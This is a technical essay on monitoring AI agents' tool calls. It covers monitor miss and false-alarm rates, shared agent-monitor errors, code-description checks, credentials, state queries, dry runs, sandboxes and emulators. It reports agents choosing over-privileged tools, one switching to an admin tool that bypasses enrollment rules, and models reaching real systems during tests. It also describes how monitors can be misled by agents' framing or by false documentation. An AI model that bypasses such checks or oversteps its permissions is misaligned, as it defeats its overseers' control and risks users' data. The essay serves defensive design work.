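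More context did reduce misses in one case. After an outside firm, Apollo Research, tested Claude Code's monitor with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the monitor more facts about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including ones Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic also added rules about handling data, so the improvement isn't due to the facts alone.

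### The cost of treating silence as danger

A developer could instead tell the monitor to assume any serious harm that the text doesn't rule out. In the model, r would become 1, and the total miss rate would fall from 14% to 4%. The price is false alarms. Let s be the share of harmless actions whose documentation leaves some serious harm open, and let f be the false alarm rate for the rest. The new false alarm rate is:

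s + (1 − s)f

Suppose s is 30% and f is 0.4%, Anthropic's rate on ordinary traffic. The new rate is then 30.3%. If the monitor reviews 10,000 actions and ten of them are harmful, the two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Harmful actions missed, out of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by what the text says | 1.4 | 40 |
| Treat silence as danger | 0.4 | 3,025 |

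The stricter policy stops one more harmful action but causes about 3,000 extra false alarms. The 30% and the ten harmful actions are again illustrative. The 30% may be too low, because few descriptions rule out much.

Whether this is worth it depends partly on who handles the alarms. If the agent does, they may cause little disruption. According to Anthropic, a false alarm usually leads to one retry, and Trębacz and colleagues describe an example from OpenAI's internal use in which the agent found a safer route after four of seven denials. But if the description of every storage call fails to rule out some harm, there may be no safer route, and the agent will have to stop and ask.

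People are poor at handling this many alarms. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic also had paid testers review sessions with a dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the average rate, stopping one more harmful action would take about 22,000 extra alarms. This estimate is optimistic because the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, while a person who reads an incomplete description has no more information about the hidden effect than the monitor has.

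The quick first pass of Claude Code's monitor is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". On its own, it misses 6.6% of the 52 real actions, compared with 17% for the full monitor, but it blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4%. In 10,000 ordinary actions, that is 850 false alarms instead of 40.

Ray's results are worse. When Ray set a small model's threshold so that it missed only about 1% of harmful items, the model blocked 78% of the harmless ones. All 23 models tested could meet a stricter target only by blocking everything. The items were 132 short instructions without context, and many of the models were small, so current monitors should do better.

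The results from Shi and colleagues' checker depended heavily on how they worded the question. When they asked a model whether a tool's description was consistent with its code, it found 47% of the real inconsistencies and wrongly flagged about 2% of the consistent tools. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of the real inconsistencies but wrongly flagged about 26% of the consistent tools. The model had the code in both cases. A monitor without the code would have even less basis for identifying false alarms.

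Treating missing documentation as a sign of danger can be practical if the policy is applied more narrowly. By default, Claude Code's monitor trusts only the working directory and the repository's own remote copies, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. It therefore blocks routine actions, such as sending code to another of the company's repositories, until someone lists that repository as trusted. The list takes a few minutes to write and prevents the same false alarm from recurring. The policy also makes more sense for calls that delete data or send it outside the company, where one miss can do more harm than thousands of interruptions.

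### Errors that the agent and the monitor share

A second model is useful because it may catch what the first one missed. If the agent and the monitor each fail to foresee 6% of harms, and their errors are independent, both miss the same harm only 0.36% of the time. But their errors aren't independent if they rely on the same documentation.

Suppose the documentation is misleading for 5% of harmful actions, and that in those cases the agent and the monitor each fail to foresee the harm 80% of the time. In the other 95%, each fails 2% of the time. Either one alone then has a failure rate of:

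0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 5.9%

If their failures were independent, both would fail in about 0.35% of cases. Instead, the rate is:

0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.02² ≈ 3.2%

With these illustrative values, joint failures are about nine times as common as one would expect from the two failure rates alone, and nearly all of them happen when the documentation is misleading.

Agents seem to trust text from tools. In an artificial assignment task, *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a false code. The model used the code in 14 of 24 trials when it came in a tool result and in none of 22 when it came in an earlier assistant message. Codex's monitor also reads tool results, so it might accept the same false claim. Claude Code's monitor doesn't receive them, so it avoids this error but can't detect a result that contradicts a description.

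A monitor can also pick up mistakes from the agent's account of its action. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the agent's written reasoning, most of the monitors that normally received it changed some of their verdicts. In one collection, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly blocked 3.2 percentage points fewer harmless actions, while Llama 4 Maverick wrongly blocked 3.6 points more. When they also hid the user's request from Gemini, removing the agent's reasoning made it catch 4.4 points fewer harmful actions in the other collection. The removal made no such difference when Gemini had the request, so it had apparently been using the reasoning to infer what the user wanted. If an agent wrongly explains that a deletion is recoverable, a monitor could rely on that claim in the same way.

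Anthropic found that giving its monitor the agent's messages and tool results made it worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The company suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the verdict. This is a good reason to leave out the agent's explanations, but leaving them out doesn't help if the error comes from the tool description.

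Adding more monitors doesn't solve this problem either. A model from another company might catch a careless mistake, such as a misread unit. But if it reads the same sentence about a 30-day trash folder and has no other information about the storage service, it will probably also conclude that the files are recoverable.

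## Checking code, permissions and current state

A monitor that has only the storage provider's sentence about a 30-day trash folder can't check whether that sentence is true. Checking requires grounding, which is evidence from the system itself. Software can gather much of this evidence without running the action, by reading the tool's code, looking up what the agent's credentials permit, and querying the data and rules the action would affect.

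### Comparing a description with code

DCIChecker, the program with which Shi and colleagues flagged about one described MCP tool in nine, is easiest to follow with an example. Li and colleagues imagine a tool with the description "Query a user's profile information from the database by user ID." In simplified form, its code is:

```python
def query_user_profile(user_id):
    profile = read_row("users", user_id)
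    update_row("users", user_id, last_access=now())
    return profile
```

The checker would examine it in six steps:

1. It finds the tool's entry point, the function that runs when a model calls the tool. To do so, it looks for the four usual ways of registering an MCP tool in Python. It also collects the tool's name, input format and description.
2. It follows the function's calls to other functions in the same project, three levels deep, and collects their code. It skips common utility libraries, such as those for arithmetic and logging.
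3. It extracts sensitive operations, such as network requests, file changes and reads of environment variables (settings in which programs often keep keys). It keeps fixed inputs, such as a web address, and puts a placeholder where the value depends on the call.
4. It asks a language model whether the description and the code agree.
5. It asks the model separately whether they disagree.
6. If the two answers differ, it shows the model both explanations and asks for a final decision.

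The answer to the first question might well be "consistent" here, since the tool does return the profile. The second question should reveal the line that changes `last_access`. That change is usually harmless, but it would matter in a company that automatically closes accounts nobody has used for a year, because each lookup would keep an unused account open.

Checking three levels of calls is enough for most tools. Shi and colleagues report that about 85% of tools had no project code beyond the second level. Only 4.7% of the calls leaving the third level led to more code in the same project, which they take as a sign that the checker misses little. But that 4.7% amounts to 1,672 calls across the 1,537 tools that reached the limit, or about one per tool, so the checker may have missed some code in a fair number of those tools.

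### How the wording of the question changes the answer

On the 400 tools that Shi and colleagues had labeled by hand, the two questions gave very different results when used separately, and arbitration kept most of the strengths of both.

| Question | Real mismatches caught, out of 197 | Consistent tools wrongly flagged, out of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Do they agree? | 93 (47%) | 4 (2%) |
| Do they disagree? | 197 (100%) | 53 (26%) |
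| Both, with arbitration | 192 (97%) | 8 (4%) |

The researchers drew half of this sample from tools the full checker had flagged and half from tools it had passed. The 97% is therefore too high, and the 47% is probably a little high too. If the first question missed all five mismatches that the full checker missed, weighting the sample to match the whole dataset would lower the 47% to about 40%. Asking about disagreement had caught those five, so the arbitration step must have dismissed some correct warnings.

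The two prompts also differ in more than one word. The first tells the model to focus on whether the tool's function matches the text, while the second tells it to look for any evidence of a deviation. The choice of prompt mattered much less for the mismatches that the researchers had planted, which were probably more obvious. The first prompt caught 92% of them.

Asking a model to find problems can make it more likely to flag code without making it much better at telling flawed code from harmless code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models 435 C and C++ functions with a security flaw and 435 harmless counterparts. When asked to identify violations of secure coding guidelines, rather than to verify that the code followed them, the models flagged 20 percentage points more of the flawed functions on average, but also 18 points more of the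 harmless ones. Only about half of the functions they flagged had a flaw, which is roughly what random flagging would achieve.

Shi and colleagues got a much better tradeoff. The share of mismatches caught rose by 53 points, while the false-flag rate rose by 24. This is possibly because their model had both the text and the code, so when it read suspiciously it could find a specific line that settled the question. If so, a monitor that has only a description will gain little from a more suspicious prompt.

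Developers who ask a monitor whether a call fits its description are using the kind of question that failed to reveal more than half of the real mismatches. Asking only for problems would cause many false alarms. It seems better to ask both questions, require each answer to cite a line of code or a setting, and settle disagreements in a further step. This extrapolates from an experiment that compared text with code and didn't ask for verdicts on actions. The further step was necessary for 38% of the sampled tools, but the work is manageable because developers can run the comparison once for each version of a tool instead of before every call.

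An undeclared operation isn't always a reason to block a tool. *SkillScope* (2026) describes a system that checks skills, which are packages of instructions and code that agents load for particular jobs. The system marks operations that don't fit a skill's declared purpose, then restricts only those that exceed what concrete user tasks require.

### What the code doesn't contain

The comparison works only for code that the checker can read, which often excludes servers on a provider's machines. Even a server on the user's machine may do little more than forward a `delete_folder` request to the storage provider. The checker could see that a request leaves the computer, but not what the provider does with it. This must be common, since nearly half of the 7,562 sensitive operations that Shi and colleagues found were network calls. Even when a provider publishes its code, the version it runs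 may differ.

Some behavior is determined only when the tool runs. A general database tool's effect depends on the command it receives, so a monitor has to examine the command as well as the code. The provider's code also doesn't contain the company's own rules. The mirroring rule is a setting in the company's storage account, so even a monitor that fully understood the provider's code would learn from it only that rules can run after a deletion.

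Code is better evidence that an effect can happen than that it can't. One line is enough to establish that the lookup tool changes `last_access`. If the checker finds no such line, the change could still happen in code it wasn't given.

### What a credential permits

A credential is a token, key or password that a service checks before it carries out a request. The service enforces the credential's limits even if the tool's documentation is wrong or incomplete. For example, if an agent's credential doesn't allow it to send email, the service will refuse any request to do so.

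Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder formalized the principle in 1975, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). Systems rarely achieve it, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out.

Suppose the company can give its agent one of two credentials for freeing up space. The broad one covers the whole storage account, including the backup site and the list of members. The narrow one allows only reading and deleting in `/projects/2023`.

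| Possible effect | Broad credential | Narrow credential |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes `/projects/2023` | Possible | Possible |
| The agent deletes `/projects/2024` | Possible | Impossible |
| The agent removes a colleague's access | Possible | Impossible |
| The agent deletes the backup directly | Possible | Impossible |
| The mirroring rule deletes the backup | Possible | Possible |

If a monitor has evidence that the agent is using the narrow credential, it can rule out damage to other projects and changes to members' access without any documentation. A mistaken path is also less of a risk, because a call to a folder the credential doesn't cover will fail.

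The narrow credential doesn't protect the backup from the mirroring rule, because the rule has access of its own, which someone granted when they set it up. Let P be the set of effects that the agent's credential permits. The call's actual effects A then have two parts:

A = A(request) ∪ A(rules), where A(request) ⊆ P

The effects that the service carries out at the agent's request are all in P, but the effects of automatic rules need not be.

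Permission also doesn't make an action harmless. Both credentials allow the deletion of `/projects/2023`, and if that was the only copy, the company loses a year's work. Whoever issued the narrow credential accepted that the agent might have to delete something in that folder, but didn't approve deleting everything there today with the trash turned off. Limiting a credential to harmless deletions would require assessing the folder's contents, which is the monitor's job.

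A credential can permit more than its intended purpose suggests. In a passage that The Daily WTF quotes, Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored its token for managing web addresses if it had known the token could also delete production volumes. A monitor should look up what a token permits instead of inferring it from the token's name.

The model also has to check the permissions of the credential the tool uses, because many tools reach outside services with their own keys. The sensitive operations in Shi and colleagues' data included 2,653 reads of environment variables, some of which presumably held such keys. If a storage tool uses an administrator's key, the agent's narrow credential won't limit what the tool can delete.

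*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which developers can restrict access: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what inputs a call can take, what data comes back, and what authority an agent passes on to a sub-agent. For the folder deletion, the inputs matter most, because permission to call `delete_folder` on any path would let the agent delete any project. But whoever sets the limits has to predict what a task will need, which is hard when the request is as vague as "free up space." If the limits are too tight, the agent can't do its work.

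Agents don't reliably choose the less powerful option. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes an agent that had to enroll a student. When the ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, the agent switched to an administrative tool that bypasses all enrollment rules. A monitor could catch this without predicting the action's effects, by checking whether a less powerful tool was available for the same job.

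### Looking up the current state

Neither the code nor the credential shows what is in `/projects/2023` today. For that, the monitor needs preliminary queries, which are read-only calls that look up the facts an action's effects depend on. For the folder deletion, they might look like this:

```
resolve("/projects/2023")    → folder 8841, no links to other folders
count_files(8841)            → 12,406 files, 31 shared with partners
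list_rules(event="delete")   → 1 rule: repeat deletion at backup site
get_setting("trash")         → off
```

The calls and results in this example are invented, but many services offer similar calls. Resolving a path or an identifier shows which data the call would reach. This check could have revealed the junctions in the September incident and the production volume at PocketOS. Counting the affected records distinguishes a cleanup of 40 rows from one of four million. In a database, the monitor can often count them by running a query with the same condition as the proposed deletion. Listing the rules, or the triggers in a database, reveals effects that no general manual could include. In this example, the results also show that the statement about the trash is false.

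The monitor has to query the right things, and it won't list automatic rules if nothing indicates that they exist. A fixed checklist for each kind of action would help. For a deletion, it could cover the target, the number of records, the rules that would run and the recovery options. But if a rule notifies another company's server, no query will show what that server does next. The monitor also has to interpret the results correctly, which the models in Gupta and colleagues' study often failed to do even with a record of every relevant change.

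Running a query also requires access. The narrow credential in the example can't read the account's rules, so the monitor may need its own read-only credential with broad access. Queries may also have side effects. Li and colleagues' lookup tool, for example, changes a record every time it runs.

### When the state changes after the check

The answers to these queries can become outdated before the action runs, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, a monitor might count 12 files in a folder and approve its deletion, but a colleague might then move 500 more into it before the deletion runs.

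Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office systems. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read staying the same. The 56 include every task where a change could cause an error, whether or not one occurred. The share is high partly because Lilienthal and Hong left out tasks that need only one call.

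Lilienthal and Hong also tried to detect the problem automatically by having GPT-4o pick out risky pairs of tools from their descriptions. This method found 25% of the exposed tasks, and only 14% when applied to the calls their own agent planned. They attribute the low detection rates to relying on descriptions alone, since their own labels also took into account the user's request and the agent's plan. Their most effective remedy was to merge the check and the action into a single tool, so the model didn't have to read one result before making the next call. In the messaging system, this reduced the average gap between the check and the action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

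Whether a gap of this size matters depends on how often the state changes. If relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one during a gap of t hours is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose someone changes the folder or its rules once every two hours on average, so that λ = 0.5. The chance of a change during a 1.7-second gap is about 0.02%, but it rises to 78% if the monitor passes the action to a person who approves it three hours later. A monitor should therefore repeat its queries after a long wait. Shortening the gap by a second hardly matters for accidental changes, but an attacker who can time the change may need only a second.

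In a browser, a page can change while the model is still deciding where to click. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes a second check immediately before the action. This reduces the risk but can't remove it, because browsers can't combine a check and a click in one indivisible step. Some APIs can combine a check with an action by accepting a version number with a request and refusing the request if the data has changed since that version. A call such as `delete_folder(id=8841, if_version=57)` would fail if a colleague had added files after the check. It would still go through if a colleague had added a new rule, unless the version number also covered rules.

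It is unclear how often this problem causes harm in practice. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers about it.

### Rules about what can be undone

*POLAR*, published in October 2026, presents a system that combines the current state with five tiers of rules that a person writes in advance. Before an agent makes a call that changes data, the system searches the rules for a way to undo the call.

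| Tier | What the rule states about the call | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| 2 | It is reversible while a certain condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | Another tool partly makes up for it, at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| 4 | It uses up something that nobody can restore | 0 |
| 5 | It has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

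The weight w, which is at most 1, expresses the author's confidence in the rule. If the agent proposes several calls at once, the lowest score counts for all of them:

score of the sequence = lowest score of any step

The system blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder and remove a member from the account. The deletion is in tier 2, with a weight of 0.99 and the condition that the trash is on. The removal is in tier 3, because someone can add the member again but the member's settings are lost. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, it scores 0.855. The sequence scores 0.855 and goes ahead if the trash is on, but if it is off, the deletion scores 0, so the whole sequence scores 0 and is blocked. Adding an email to the sequence would also reduce its score to 0.

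Using the weakest step's score prevents several safe calls from hiding a dangerous one, but the result doesn't reflect accumulated losses. Ten removals in a row would still score 0.855, although their combined loss could be considerable.

The researchers tested the system with six small or older models as customer service agents for a simulated airline, retailer and telecom company. Task reward, scored from 0 to 1, reflects whether the agent completed its task correctly. Average reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company.

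| Domain | Models whose reward rose | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Weaker agents at the airline gained the most, and the two strongest agents in retail lost the most. In retail, the system most often blocked calls for returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often have good reason to request.

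The search for undo steps may not have produced the gains. In a separate test with one airline agent, the researchers kept only the tier 1 rules. The airline has none, so the system blocked nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full set of rules. Presumably some tasks call for no changes, and a weak agent gets those right when it can't change anything.

Reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. Suppose an agent is about to cancel the wrong customer's flight. If the system blocks the call and the agent gives up, the task fails and earns nothing, just as it would have if the cancellation had gone through and the customer had lost the flight. Reward can also rise because the system blocked a trivial, easily corrected mistake. To measure prevented harm, someone would have to judge whether each blocked call was harmful and whether the customer had authorized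 it. The researchers logged 1,745 blocked decisions but have no such labels for them.

Handwritten rules can repeat the omissions of the documentation they are based on. The system blocks any tool that has no rule, but an incomplete set of rules is dangerous. Suppose `delete_folder` also emails everyone who had access to the folder, and the provider's manual doesn't mention this. Someone who relies on the manual would write the rule about the trash but not the one about the email, and the deletion would score 0.99. *POLAR* acknowledges that a missing rule about an irreversible effect can lead to a false approval, but the researchers haven't measured how often rule authors make such mistakes.

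An outright error in the documentation can enter the rules in the same way. In April 2026, an author who relied on Railway's 48-hour window for undoing volume deletions might have put the API call in tier 2. But antjanlaban had already learned that the window didn't apply to that call. The system wouldn't have caught the error, because it doesn't run the undo steps to test them.

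## Testing an action before it takes effect

Queries can reveal that a rule will run after a deletion, but someone still has to work out what the rule will do. A more direct way to find out is to try the action where it can't do lasting harm. If c is a stand-in for the real state v, a trial of action a looks like this:

(c, a) → c′

The differences between c and c′ are the predicted effects. The prediction is correct if c matches v in everything the effects depend on and includes everything the action changes. Four kinds of trial use different stand-ins, and each has its own drawbacks and misses different effects.

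| Method | What runs | Time per trial | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The real software, which stops before saving anything | Seconds to minutes | Whatever happens after saving |
| Sandbox | The real command, on a copy of its surroundings | Seconds, plus any copying | Outside services and data missing from the copy |
| Emulator | An imitation of the tool | Seconds per call | Behavior that nobody described or observed |
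| Learned predictor | A model trained on past runs | Milliseconds | Systems unlike those in its training data |

### Dry runs

A dry run is a mode in which software reports what an action would do without doing it. Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, sets up servers, databases and other cloud resources to match a text file. Its `plan` command compares the file with the existing resources and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. According to HashiCorp, a user can save the plan to a file and have Terraform carry it out later, so a monitor can review the same plan that will run. Without a saved plan, the `apply` command makes a new one, which may differ if something has changed since the review.

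Some details are missing from a plan because they don't exist yet. In a HashiCorp tutorial, for example, the plan lists a new resource's identifier as "known after apply". A plan can also list changes that never happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* traces this to configurations that look up data that depends on a resource about to change. Terraform can't read the new data in advance, so it marks everything that uses the data as possibly changing. This may cause a false alarm, but that is safer than missing a real change.

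A Terraform plan can also leave out a real effect, which is worse, because it lists only the changes Terraform itself would make. If PocketOS had managed its database volume through Terraform, a plan to destroy the volume would presumably not have listed the backups that Railway deleted with it.

Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers, has a dry run that also tests some local rules. The real server receives the request, fills in missing values, checks it and passes it through the admission controllers. These programs can reject or alter a request, and a company can add its own. The server then returns the resulting object without storing it (Kubernetes, 2019).

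An admission controller might have side effects of its own while it handles the request. The Kubernetes design document *KEP-576* lists built-in controllers with this problem, including the one that enforces limits on resources. It also requires outside controllers to declare that they support dry runs. If a controller that would handle the request hasn't declared this, the server rejects the whole dry run. This applies the open reading of silence, since the server treats a missing declaration as a possible side effect. But the declaration is itself documentation, and a controller's author could get it wrong.

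A dry run mainly misses what happens after a change is stored. In Kubernetes, other programs watch the stored objects and do most of the work, such as starting software or freeing disks. A dry run stores nothing, so these programs have nothing to react to. The documentation for Knative, a Kubernetes add-on, warns that they don't act during a dry run, that no software starts and that the server doesn't contact external systems. A dry run might reveal the company's mirroring rule if the rule were an admission controller, but would miss it if the rule waited for a stored change.

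Databases allow a closer rehearsal. A transaction groups several changes so that the database keeps either all of them or none. A monitor can make the proposed deletion inside a transaction, look at the result and then roll everything back:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM projects WHERE year = 2023;
SELECT count(*) FROM backups WHERE year = 2023;
ROLLBACK;
```

If a trigger deletes the backup records along with the projects, the count of backup records will be zero, and the rollback will restore both. Because the trial runs on the real database with real data, it can reveal interactions between triggers that nobody has documented.

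Trying a change in a database and then rolling it back still has limits. Rules that wait until the database has committed a change won't run. If a trigger calls a program that sends an email, the rollback won't recall the email. Some commands can't be tested this way. In MySQL, for example, dropping a table commits the change at once. The trial can also lock the affected rows and make other users wait, which could be a serious problem on a busy production database.

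A monitor should confirm that a tool supports dry runs before requesting one. If the tool doesn't support them, the service may ignore `dry_run=true`, as with the invented `keep_backup` option, and carry out the deletion. Even a supported dry run can be out of date, because a developer may add an effect to the real action and forget to add it to the preview.

### Running a command on a copy

Many commands have no dry run, but a sandbox can let them run on a copy. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, describe a sandbox for shell commands on Linux. A single trial has six steps:

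1. The sandbox presents the computer's folders as a read-only layer and puts an empty, writable layer on top. This avoids copying every file.
2. It starts the command in an isolated environment that contains only these layers and a few basic devices.
3. The command runs. If it changes or deletes a file, the sandbox records the change in the upper layer and leaves the original alone.
4. Meanwhile, a tracer records the command's file-related requests to the operating system.
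5. When the command has finished, the sandbox compares the upper layer with the original files. It classifies each difference, for example as a file created, modified or removed.
6. It deletes the upper layer.

The comparison shows the net change, while the trace also records steps that leave no difference, such as reading a file of passwords or creating a temporary file and then deleting it.

*Flowsh* (2026) describes a shell for AI agents that focuses on what commands read. A monitor in the operating system's kernel identifies each file by its internal number, so it recognizes the same file even when a command reaches it through a link. If recording fails, Flowsh treats the command as if it may have read any file. This could cause false alarms, but it prevents a command from looking harmless just because its reads weren't recorded.

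Some simpler tracers can't trace every program. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (2020) describes one that works by replacing a standard library on Linux, so it can't trace programs that bypass the library, as programs written in Go typically do. An empty trace from such a tool doesn't show that a program left the files alone.

A before-after comparison would have helped in the September incident, when a cleanup script apparently followed links out of a test folder. Running the script in a sandbox that included the live project would have shown about 48,000 deletions in that project. The script ran on Windows, so the sandbox would have needed a different mechanism from the Linux one. Copying only the test folder could have been dangerous, because links in the copy might still have led to the live files.

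An action's effects over the network are harder to contain. Caruca traces only requests related to files, so a developer would have to add a record of network traffic. If the sandbox blocks the network, a program that has to log in somewhere will stop early and its later effects won't appear, but if the sandbox allows the connection, any upload will actually send the data. A reasonable compromise is to block connections but record each attempt. One blocked attempt would have been enough warning about the tool that claimed to convert a local PDF but sent it to an outside service.

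Developers also have to check that the isolation works. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The prompts had wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Developers should therefore try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before running any risky action there.

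### Learning specifications from execution

A single trial predicts the effect of one action in one state. Caruca, a system by Lamprou and colleagues, runs a command many times with different options and files and derives a reusable specification from the results. For `rm`, which deletes files, Caruca generated about 8.7 million combinations of options, arguments and file states.

A language model reads the manual only to learn which options exist and what inputs they take, and trials then show the effects. If a documented option has an undocumented effect on files, the trials can reveal it, but an option missing from the manual may never be tried. The model described the syntax perfectly for 116 of 120 commands, but it missed three options for the `sort` command.

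Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of the 60 commands that had handwritten ones. It failed on `git` because it doesn't create the folder with a project history that `git` needs. Most of the handwritten specifications concern whether a command can safely run in parallel. Another 18 describe effects on files, and Caruca matched all of them. This is strong evidence for the method on ordinary file commands, but the score doesn't measure whether the specifications include every effect that might be relevant to a monitor.

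The coverage figure also depends on assumptions. The researchers collected 666,468 command lines from public scripts and counted 98% as covered by Caruca's trials. Only about 10% were exact matches. Most of the others count as covered only if a command behaves the same way with different text in its arguments. That assumption is plausible for a command that prints text but wrong for `xargs`, which can run any command its arguments name. Caruca would also miss an effect that occurs only when `rm` receives five files.

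The trials include files, folders and missing paths but not links, so the resulting specification for `rm` wouldn't have shown the danger in a folder full of links to live data. They also don't vary environment variables, so they miss any behavior that depends on them. A monitor could avoid some of these gaps by using Caruca's targeted mode, which tests a particular command with chosen options and surroundings.

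Testing is manageable for most commands because nobody has to repeat the trials before every call. Testing up to two options at a time would cover over 99% of the collected command lines and take an hour or less for 103 of 120 commands. The image converter `convert` would take about 99 hours. A new version of a command could behave differently, though, and would need new trials.

*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model an API's description and the results of actual calls, then asks for a better description. This can correct a false statement about what a call returns, but it probably won't reveal that a profile lookup also changes the user's last-access date, because that change may not appear in the response. To find it, someone would have to compare the database before and after the call,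 which a company can do for its own tools but often can't do for a provider's.

### Emulated tools

An emulator imitates a tool, so evaluators can test an agent without the real service. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early emulator for AI agents. When an agent calls a tool, a language model reads the tool's description and writes a plausible response. The agent continues as if the call had worked, and evaluators look for dangerous behavior.

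*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that ToolEmu covers 311 tools and 144 test cases, and that an evaluation takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in real sandboxes. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found to be real risks. The survey calls the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but this figure is the share of reported failures that were wrong, not the share of safe behavior that ToolEmu flagged.

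*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) used an adversarial version of ToolEmu, which sets up states in which an agent is more likely to fail. Such an emulator might make up a rule that deletes backups, which would be a good test of whether an agent checks for one. But to judge a real deletion, a monitor needs evidence of whether the company actually has that rule, and a made-up rule doesn't provide any.

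An emulator built from documentation also inherits its false statements and omissions. If the storage provider's manual still describes the discontinued trash folder, the emulator will move the deleted files to a simulated trash folder, and the monitor will conclude that they are recoverable. In the earlier notation, the emulator calculates the stated effects D and presents them as the actual effects A. The trial can look like independent confirmation of the manual, even though its result comes from the manual.

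Evaluations can reward this mistake. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) presents a model that imitates more than 7,000 real APIs. One of its grading prompts tells the judge to prioritize agreement with the documentation over similarity to the API's real response. That makes sense if several responses would be acceptable, but an emulator that copies an error in the documentation would get a good grade.

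#### Comparing emulators with real tools

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much documentation leaves out. They built two emulators of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application. One relied only on documentation. For the other, people wrote valid calls and a language model generated faulty ones. The researchers ran both kinds on the real service, and a model then wrote code to reproduce the behavior they observed.

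Both emulators were tested on 50 recorded calls, 25 that had succeeded and 25 that had failed. Each emulator started every test with the same data as the real service, so missing data wouldn't count against it.

| Emulator | Successful calls reproduced | Failed calls reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from documentation | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Built from observed calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

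Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so documentation alone was barely useful for predicting whether a call would work. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the emulator applying constraints that don't exist. The sample is small and comes from one application, but a difference of 36 percentage points is hard to dismiss. However, the result covers only whether calls succeed, and a tool can return "success" whether or not the call had side effects, such as emailing everyone in the company.

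Source code can be an even better basis. In *MIRAGE*, Zhang (2026) had a language model imitate services that other programs depend on, such as a payment service that declines charges above $100. The test covered 110 scenarios in three software systems. An imitation passed only if its responses had the right structure and values.

The model passed 93% of the scenarios when it had the source code, records of past traffic and the calling program's code, and 18% without the source code. Replaying recorded traffic reproduced none of the scenarios, partly because most of the traffic records didn't include the text of the responses. On a custom system that could not have been in any model's training data, the model with source code still passed 87%.

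Stronger models didn't make up for the missing code. Zhang took 90 scenarios that the original model had failed without source code and gave them to Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, which together solved only 11. By contrast, adding one example response raised the share of scenarios with the right structure from 33% to 77%. This supports the earlier argument that a better model can't determine a fact missing from its input. The model received traffic records and calling code instead of a manual, so the 18% isn't a score for working from documentation.

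The emulation cost between $0.16 and $0.82 per service and took about 1.5 to 3 seconds per request. Zhang also points out that ToolEmu's evaluation checked only whether responses were plausible and never compared them with those of a real service.

Some judgments need less accuracy. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judged whether agents had completed their tasks, using either real or simulated tools. It recognized 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures with either. An emulator may therefore be good enough to catch a call that doesn't do its job, but whether the call also does something else is a separate question.

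Long sequences are likely to be harder to emulate. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models predicted a program's results less accurately as it made more interdependent changes to its state. An early mistake can also affect every later response. If an emulator fails to account for the agent deleting a folder, for example, it may wrongly allow the agent to copy files from that folder.

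#### Emulating whole services

Emulators are attractive for cloud services because a real test account can be expensive and slow to set up. Developers have long written emulators by hand, but they struggle to keep up with the services. Project Vera (2026) found that LocalStack, a popular emulator of Amazon's cloud, covered only about 11% of the calls in one firewall service.

Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose having language models write emulators from providers' documentation. They argue that providers have strong commercial reasons to keep this documentation thorough and current. That may be true of large providers in general, but it is risky to assume for rare, destructive calls. For example, an emulator built from Railway's documentation in April 2026 might have wrongly applied the 48-hour recovery window to volumes deleted through the API. Project Vera also warns that simply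 asking a model to write a cloud emulator produces faulty code.

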